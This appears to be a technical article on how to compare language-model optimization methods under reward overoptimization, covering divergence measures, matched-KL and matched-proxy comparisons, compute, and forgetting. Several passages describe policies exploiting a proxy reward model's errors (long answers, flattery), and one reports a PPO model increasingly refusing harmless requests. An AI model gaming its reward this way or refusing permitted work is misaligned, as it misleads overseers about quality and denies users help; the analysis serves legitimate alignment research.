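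Best-of-n limits the density ratio, but this does not prevent overoptimization. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that in some cases its loss of gold reward, relative to a good reference policy, grows roughly in proportion to ε · √n. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose with n and then fell. Their alternative approximates the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty by accepting or rejecting samples from the base policy, and its accuracy did not fall as the number of samples increased. Aminian and colleagues report that soft best-of-n also helps, especially when the proxy is poor. This may be partly because it lowers the limit on the density ratio, which is 17 instead of 100 when n = 100, scores are between 0 and 1, and b = 3.

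Matching methods on chi-squared instead of KL would change their ranking. Exponential tilting gives the most proxy reward at a given KL, but when matched to best-of-100 on chi-squared, it gains only 1.98 standard deviations, while best-of-100 gains 2.51. The largest possible gain at that chi-squared divergence is 2.52. The policy that achieves it assigns zero probability to responses below a cut-off score and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by a factor that increases linearly with the score.

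Measured by chi-squared divergence, policies trained by reinforcement learning would also be much further from the base policy than best-of-n is. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so it is at least 485 million for a policy with a KL of 20 nats. Best-of-n would need n to be nearly a billion to match that.

Papers use different conventions for chi-squared. Both papers by Huang and colleagues halve it, and the 2024 paper also uses the average density ratio without subtracting 1. Best-of-100 therefore has a chi-squared of 49.3, or 24.6 when halved, or 50.3 without subtracting 1.

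#### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence connects the other measures. It approaches KL as the order α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. A higher order gives more weight to large ratios. Conveniently, Rényi divergence is in nats at every order.

The Rényi divergence of best-of-100 rises only from 3.6 nats at order 1, which is KL, to 4.6 at infinite order, while that of the policy that favours the one-in-a-billion response rises from 3.6 to 19.1. Plotting the divergence at several orders would therefore show a difference that KL alone does not. When scores are normally distributed, an exponential tilt's Rényi divergence of order α is α times its KL, so the ranking of methods depends on the chosen order. No order is right for every purpose, and a researcher who chose the order after seeing the results could pick one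 that favours their preferred method.

#### Largest density ratio

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), directly limits the largest density ratio. It ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction f in proportion to their base probabilities, so each of these actions becomes 1/f times as likely. Redrawing responses until one reaches a threshold score has the same effect.

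A limit on the largest density ratio also limits harm that the proxy reward fails to detect. A policy whose density ratio never exceeds t has an average harm of at most t times the base policy's. This holds for any nonnegative measure of harm, even if the proxy gives the most harmful responses its highest scores. Best-of-100 has a density ratio of at most 100, so its average harm is at most 100 times the base policy's.

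According to the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, quantilizing gives the highest proxy reward for a given limit on the density ratio. For normally distributed scores and a limit of 100, sampling from the top 1 percent raises the mean score by 2.67 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. An exponential tilt by an unbounded score has an unbounded density ratio, so ranking methods by their maximum density ratio would put it last at every KL.

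The largest ratio can also exaggerate a change. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a million gives a ratio of 1,000 but adds only 0.001 to the chi-squared divergence. The increase matters if the response would cause a disaster, but not if it only contains a spelling mistake.

### Estimating these measures from samples

For best-of-n, the values can be calculated from n without measurement. For a trained model, chi-squared is the average density ratio over the model's own responses, minus 1. Each ratio can be calculated from the two models' token probabilities, but the average can depend on a few very large ratios. For an exponential tilt with normal scores, estimating the average to within 10 percent takes about 140,000 responses at 3.6 nats and about 50 billion at 10 nats. Estimating KL with the same relative precision takes about 55 and 20 responses, respectively.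 Smaller samples usually give a chi-squared value that is far too low, and the problem is worse at higher Rényi orders.

Sampling works better when the rare response has become common. A few dozen samples would reveal the density ratio of the policy that writes the one-in-a-billion response 20 percent of the time. A response that rises from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 is harder to catch. It contributes about 10,000 to chi-squared, but a test with 1,000 responses would miss it 90 percent of the time. The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so sampling can show that a policy exceeds a limit on the ratio but not that it stays within it.

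Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence differently because the probability of reaching a given situation is not available in their simulated environments. They train a second network to distinguish the optimized policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and convert its output into an estimated density ratio. The estimate can be wrong where the base policy provides few examples, which is where the ratios are largest.

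### Changes that have nothing to do with the reward

Like KL, all these measures cover the whole change in the policy, not just the part aimed at the reward. In the toy bridge example, the tilted policy has a chi-squared divergence of 2.25, and the reworded policy has one of 1.30 even though it gains no proxy reward.

Harmless changes can weigh more heavily in these measures than in KL. Suppose training makes a model begin every answer with a polite phrase that the base policy uses once in a million answers. This alone produces a KL of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million. A dangerous phrase with the same base probability would produce the same values. A penalty based on density ratios would discourage both equally, so it could prevent useful changes along with harmful ones.

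Applying these measures only to the distribution of proxy scores would leave out changes in wording that don't affect the score. But it would also fail to show that a dangerous response had become common if it scored the same as ordinary ones.

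## Matching on KL, proxy score, compute or best result

Researchers can compare two optimization methods at equal KL, equal proxy score, equal compute, or each method's best result. These comparisons measure different things, and the winner can depend on which one is used, even within a single experiment.

| What the comparison holds equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| KL from the base policy | Which method gains more quality for the same departure from the base model? |
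| Proxy score | Which method turns the same apparent improvement into more real quality? |
| Compute | Which method gives better answers for the same cost? |
| Nothing, since each method is at its best | Which method can reach the highest quality if developers know when to stop? |

### One invented data set, compared four ways

Suppose the gold reward follows the two formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted, but with coefficients invented for this example: d · (1 − 0.2d) for best-of-n and d · (0.6 − 0.2 ln d) for reinforcement learning. Suppose also that each unit of d raises the proxy score by 1.3 standard deviations of the base policy's scores for best-of-n and by 1.0 for reinforcement learning.

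| What the comparison holds equal | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| KL of 4 nats | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| KL of 25 nats | 0 | 1.39 |
| Proxy score of 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Proxy score of 2.6 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Proxy score of 5 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| At most 16 draws per answer | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| Best result | 1.25 | 1.48 |

The same curves favor best-of-n when the methods are matched at 4 nats and reinforcement learning when their best results are compared. The curves cross at 9.9 nats, so the result of a matched-KL comparison also depends on which KL the researchers choose.

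The comparison at 25 nats can't be run in practice, because best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws per answer. The gold reward of zero for best-of-n in that row is an extrapolation of the formula. Its gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws, and the crossing point takes about 54,000.

The best results also occur at very different distances from the base policy. Reinforcement learning reaches its highest gold reward at 55 nats, nearly nine times the KL of the best-of-n peak, and that reward is 0.23 higher. Whether the gain is worth the extra drift depends on whether the drift does harm that the gold reward doesn't measure.

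### Equal proxy scores

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy score. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike on this plot than when plotted against KL. Reinforcement learning still needs a larger rise in proxy score at first to match the gold reward of best-of-n, and then peaks at a higher gold reward. The plot cuts off the reinforcement learning curves at a proxy score of 1.6 for readability, so it doesn't show how the two methods compare under much stronger optimization.

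#### Why the proxy score can replace KL

If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, and both average zero, the gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any gain in proxy score. That fraction is the gold reward's share of the total variance. When gold reward and noise vary equally, responses that score 2 on the proxy have an average gold reward of 1, whether they were the best of ten draws or the best of ten thousand. A method that selects only by proxy score therefore has a mean gold reward of half its mean proxy score, and knowing its KL doesn't improve that prediction. Gao and colleagues prove that this also holds approximately if the noise is not normal but stays within a narrow range.

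The argument holds only if the method leaves the mix of responses at each proxy score as it was in the base policy. Best-of-n does this, but a trained policy may not. For example, it might learn a style that the proxy ignores and the gold reward penalizes, which would make its gold reward lower than expected from its proxy score. This is one possible reason for the larger initial gap in reinforcement learning, though the experiment doesn't test it.

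Matching the mean proxy score is also enough only if gold reward is linear in proxy score. Suppose the average gold reward at proxy score p is p − 0.2p², so that very high scores are misleading. Best-of-10 and an exponential tilt can both have a mean proxy score of 1.54, but the tilted policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.59. More of its responses therefore fall in the misleading range, and its mean gold reward is 0.87, compared with 1.00 for best-of-10.

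The choice of axis can change whether a method looks harmful. In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty made no difference to gold reward when plotted against KL, but it looks harmful when plotted against proxy score, because the penalized runs need a higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward.

#### Where matching on proxy score breaks down

The fixed share no longer applies once a policy writes responses unlike those the proxy reward model was trained on. Two methods can then reach the same proxy score by exploiting different errors in the reward model. For example, one might lead to very long answers and the other to flattery, and these may not be equally bad.

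An example from Gao and colleagues shows how weakly proxy and gold scores can be related on a single prompt. They asked a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy to choose the best of n answers. The best of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the best of 3,000 was about a bore hole. Both wrong answers had a proxy score of 0.90, but their gold scores were −0.34 and 0.27. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this scatter, but it doesn't remove errors that a method makes on every prompt.

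**Different or rescaled proxies.** The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy to fit labels showing how strongly the gold model preferred one response over the other. The proxies had been trained on labels that recorded only the winner, which had distorted the scale of their scores.

Even after rescaling, equal scores from two proxies don't imply equal quality. Suppose the gold reward has a variance of 1, and two proxies add noise with variances of 1 and 0.25. A gain of 2 in proxy score then means a gain of 1.0 in gold reward with the noisier proxy and 1.6 with the other. A matched-proxy comparison should therefore use the same proxy for all methods.

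Comparing methods at equal proxy score can favour DPO and related methods, because they never optimized against the proxy. If the proxy's noise is as variable as the gold reward, best-of-n gains only 0.5 in gold reward for each unit of proxy score, because half of what it selects is noise. A DPO policy whose errors are unrelated to the proxy's hasn't selected for that noise, so it gains a full unit of gold reward. If the policy and the proxy learned from the same comparisons, they probably share some errors, which would put DPO's gain between 0.5 and 1.

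*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) introduces P3O, a variant of PPO that learns from pairs of responses, and tests it on summarization and dialogue. On summarization, DPO had a 25 percent higher KL than P3O at the same proxy reward. The paper also compares methods by win rate, judged both by the reward model and by GPT-4. The two were highly correlated, but the reward model's win rates needed an adjustment for KL before they agreed with GPT-4's. Policies with equal proxy rewards but different KLs could therefore differ in win rate when GPT-4 was the judge.

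### Equal KL as equal drift

The case for matching on KL is strongest when the aim is to keep what the base model can already do. Beirami and colleagues argue that a small KL from the reference policy is desirable because it implies that the reference policy's capabilities are largely preserved. On this view, the KL that reinforcement learning adds through changes the reward ignores should still count against it, because those changes are also departures from a model that developers have already tested.

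This argument assumes that KL predicts how much a model loses. Researchers have tested this assumption by studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on a new task.

#### Evidence that KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty.

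To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small problem in which training could run to completion. A simple neural network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained only on the digits, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Many policies at different distances from the starting network therefore had perfect accuracy. The loss of accuracy on clothing followed a single curve when plotted against KL, whichever training method had produced the network. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. For the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

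Their KL is measured from the base policy to the trained policy, the reverse of the direction used in overoptimization plots. The choice mattered little in the small problem, where the usual direction predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93. Changes in the network's weights and internal activations were much worse predictors, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58.

The most convincing test changed the KL deliberately, using supervised fine-tuning on digit labels chosen to give perfect accuracy with the least KL. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that distance from the starting policy matters more for forgetting than the type of training, at least in a small network.

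These results can probably be reconciled with the finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n. Shenfeld and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on answers from an outside source, which can move a model far from its base policy. They also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the base that always earns the reward. That policy redraws from the base policy until an answer is correct, which makes it a relative of best-of-n. In practice, reinforcement learning seems to stay closer to the base policy than supervised fine-tuning does, but to move further from it than selection does.

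#### Evidence that it predicts poorly

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but the link with KL was weaker. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and lost accuracy was 0.52, so a linear fit on KL explains about 27 percent of the variation in lost accuracy. The table shows the results for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was trained on one task at a time and tested on others. The loss is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points. The KL is again from the base policy to the trained policy.

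| Training method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on its own correct answers | KL 25.0, loss 3.0 | KL 3.0, loss 14.0 | KL 896, loss 19.5 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | KL 47.8, loss 6.2 | KL 9.2, loss 11.9 | KL 847, loss 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | KL 1.5, loss 0.6 | KL 0.4, loss 0.5 | KL 34.9, loss 0.9 |

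Within each column, reinforcement learning has the smallest KL and the smallest loss, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But a KL of 3.0 on general knowledge came with a loss of 14 points, while a KL of 34.9 on arithmetic puzzles came with a loss of less than one point. A given KL therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of forgetting, even for one model.

Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty. In most cases the penalty made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting. They conclude that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities mainly because it trains on responses the model itself writes.

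*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports still less consistent results for models trained on documents. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were trained on synthetic news stories or biomedical texts. The paper correlates KL per token on the training texts with losses in instruction following and mathematics. After training on the news stories, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. After training on the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six points, so it must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5 percent level. The results don't show that more KL reduces forgetting, but they also don't support KL as a dependable predictor of it.

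The same paper tests a KL penalty as a way to prevent forgetting. After training on the news stories, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty, but only to 36.2 with it.

#### Which prompts the KL covers

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. It proves that the loss of reward on an old task is bounded by the KL between the old and new policies on text from that task. The usual KL penalty covers only prompts from the new task, so it can prevent forgetting only if those prompts are close enough to the old ones. Otherwise, the policy can stay close to its starting point on the new prompts and still change a great deal elsewhere.

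Overoptimization studies also usually measure KL on prompts like those used in training. The KL they report therefore gives little information about drift on other kinds of requests, unless the changes happen to generalize in the same way for every method.

Even when KL is measured on the right prompts, the values common in these studies guarantee little about accuracy. The earlier limit on gains for bounded scores also applies to losses, so a KL of K nats on a task can lower accuracy by at most √(K/2). That is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 100 points and gives no guarantee. If a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, a policy that never answers it correctly can have a KL of only 1.6 nats. Models with a KL of 10 nats can still be useful because real training rarely changes a model so destructively, but their usefulness is an empirical finding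 that doesn't follow from the KL value.

Best-of-n limits KL on every prompt, including untested ones, and matching on KL does not account for this advantage. The KL of best-of-16 never exceeds about 1.8 nats, whereas a trained policy that averages 1.8 nats on test prompts could reach 20 nats on some other kind of request. Developers can also apply best-of-n to only some requests, leaving the base policy's answers to the rest unchanged.

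### Equal compute

Training uses a lot of compute once, while best-of-n uses extra compute for every answer. A matched-compute comparison must therefore specify how many answers the system will produce over its lifetime.

Suppose a training run, including the runs that developers discarded while tuning it, uses as much compute as generating 10 million answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers for each one it returns, so it uses less compute than training until the system has returned about 670,000 answers. For best-of-100, the limit is about 100,000. Training therefore uses less compute than best-of-n for a popular chat assistant, but more for a research prototype.

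Best-of-n also has rapidly diminishing returns, which matters when a study compares methods at whatever settings are practical to run. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-16 with PPO, DPO and two other preference-training methods, starting from the same supervised model based on LLaMA-7B. On one set of harmful prompts that differed from the training data, at a temperature of 1, the starting model complied with 91.3 percent of requests, best-of-16 with 73.9 percent, DPO with 2.4 percent and PPO with 2.0 percent.

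Best-of-16 could not have matched the trained policies on this test, because it can refuse only if at least one of its 16 draws is a refusal. If the starting model complies 91.3 percent of the time on average, the chance that all 16 draws comply is at least 0.913¹⁶, or 23 percent, even with a perfect reward model. Reducing compliance to 2 percent would take at least 43 draws per prompt, and more if the model almost never refuses some requests. The actual compliance rate was 73.9 percent, far above the 23 percent minimum, so the reward model probably missed some refusals, or many prompts had none to choose from. Training was more effective than 16 draws, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the sample limit.

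Several techniques reduce the compute needed for selection. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise best-of-n generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with about a tenth of the n. Speculative rejection abandons unpromising answers before they are complete. Training a model to imitate best-of-n moves the compute from use to training. A study that reports compute should specify which version it used, since ordinary best-of-n may overstate the compute needed for selection by a factor of ten.

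### Best results and tuning effort

Comparing peaks, meaning the best gold reward along each curve, avoids the KL axis and answers the question developers often care about most. But developers don't see the gold reward, so they decide when to stop training based on the proxy score, the KL or a small number of human judgements, and may stop before or after the peak.

In the invented data set, gold reward peaks at 1.25 for best-of-n and 1.48 for reinforcement learning. If developers go 50 percent past the distance at which each method peaks, best-of-n falls 25 percent to 0.94 and reinforcement learning falls 11 percent to 1.32. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore grows when developers stop imprecisely. With other curves, the method with the higher peak could be the riskier choice.

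#### Peaks reward the method with more attempts

A reported peak is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to be too high, and the bias grows with the number of measurements. Suppose every checkpoint of two methods has the same true win rate, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The best of 4 checkpoints will exceed the true value by about 3.1 points on average, and the best of 20 by about 5.6. The method with 20 checkpoints would therefore appear about 2.5 points better on average through luck. Choosing the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

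More attempts also give a method a real advantage, because developers are more likely to find good settings. Best-of-n has only one setting, n, while PPO has a learning rate, a clipping range, a KL coefficient and several other settings. Gao and colleagues used mostly default settings, which may therefore have lowered PPO's peak.

New methods aren't always tuned. The algorithm in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* roughly matched PPO while using default settings that earlier work had optimized for PPO. The paper suggests that tuning the new algorithm might improve it considerably. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it.

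#### A method can fall short of its own objective

In their 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues varied the settings of every method when they trained models to write positive movie reviews. PPO had target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and DPO had β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. They measured the true reward and the KL every 100 steps across 22 runs in total. DPO had a higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

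The last result reflects PPO's training more than its objective. The optimum for PPO with access to the true reward is the exponential tilt by that reward, which is the best possible policy at its KL. If PPO had reached that optimum, no other method could have beaten it at the same KL. The gap therefore measures how far this PPO setup fell short of its optimum, and is not evidence that direct preference methods in general use KL more efficiently.

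#### Limiting the KL of one method

Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep its KL below 6, because at higher values the model increasingly refused harmless requests. They describe no such limit for DPO or the other two trained methods, which ran with a fixed coefficient. Best-of-16 had a KL of at most 1.8 nats.

The study concludes that PPO best balances brief answers with helpful refusals, and that DPO tends to write long answers. Both may be true of the methods, but PPO is the only trained method whose drift the researchers deliberately limited, so some of DPO's extra length could come from drifting further. Capping every method at 6 nats, or reporting the KL of each, would help distinguish these explanations.

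The cap was set because false refusals rose with KL for this PPO model. Researchers who want a KL limit could look for the KL at which each method begins to cause a specific harm like this. That value may differ between methods.

#### Different ways to draw a curve

Reward–KL curves can look alike even when researchers drew them in different ways. *LIRE* (2024) introduces a preference-training method that learns from ranked lists of responses, and draws its curves by changing the sampling temperature. The paper concludes that LIRE has much higher rewards than PPO at similar KLs. These curves show how reward and KL vary with the randomness of sampling from a trained model, not with further training, so their shape can't show whether training has gone past the point of overoptimization.

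The choice of which variants to plot also affects the comparison. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* tested two versions of P3O on summarization. One reached a slightly higher reward but had a worse trade-off between reward and KL, so the paper plotted only the other. That choice makes sense if the goal is high reward at a given KL, but the omitted version would win a comparison of best results.

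### What a comparison should report

A study doesn't have to choose one axis if it publishes enough data for readers to use any of them. It should report:

- **Curves over the shared KL range.** Plot all methods over the range of KL that every method actually reached, and mark where each method's measurements end. With best-of-1,000, that range stops at about 6 nats. Fitted curves beyond the measurements should look different from the rest.
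- **Proxy and gold reward at every point.** Use the same prompts and the same proxy for all methods, and give scores in standard deviations of the base policy's scores. Readers can then redraw the plot with proxy score on the horizontal axis. For direct preference methods, say which data the proxy learned from.
- **The KL estimator for each method.** If two estimators share an axis, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, give the likely error of each.
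- **How the points on each curve differ.** They may come from different values of β, different KL targets, successive checkpoints or different sampling temperatures.
- **Peaks with tuning effort.** Give the number of runs, settings and checkpoints behind each peak, and the score of the chosen model on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
- **Cost.** Give the number of draws per answer, the number of responses generated during training, and the cost of discarded runs.
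- **Losses on other tasks.** A study that matches on KL in order to preserve abilities should test some of those abilities, and measure KL on those prompts too.

If the KL ranges of two methods don't overlap, the study can't support a matched-KL claim, even if a formula fits each curve well. It can still compare the methods' best results or compute use. To compare the methods at the same KL, researchers would need lower-KL results from the method with the larger KL, for example from checkpoints saved early in training.
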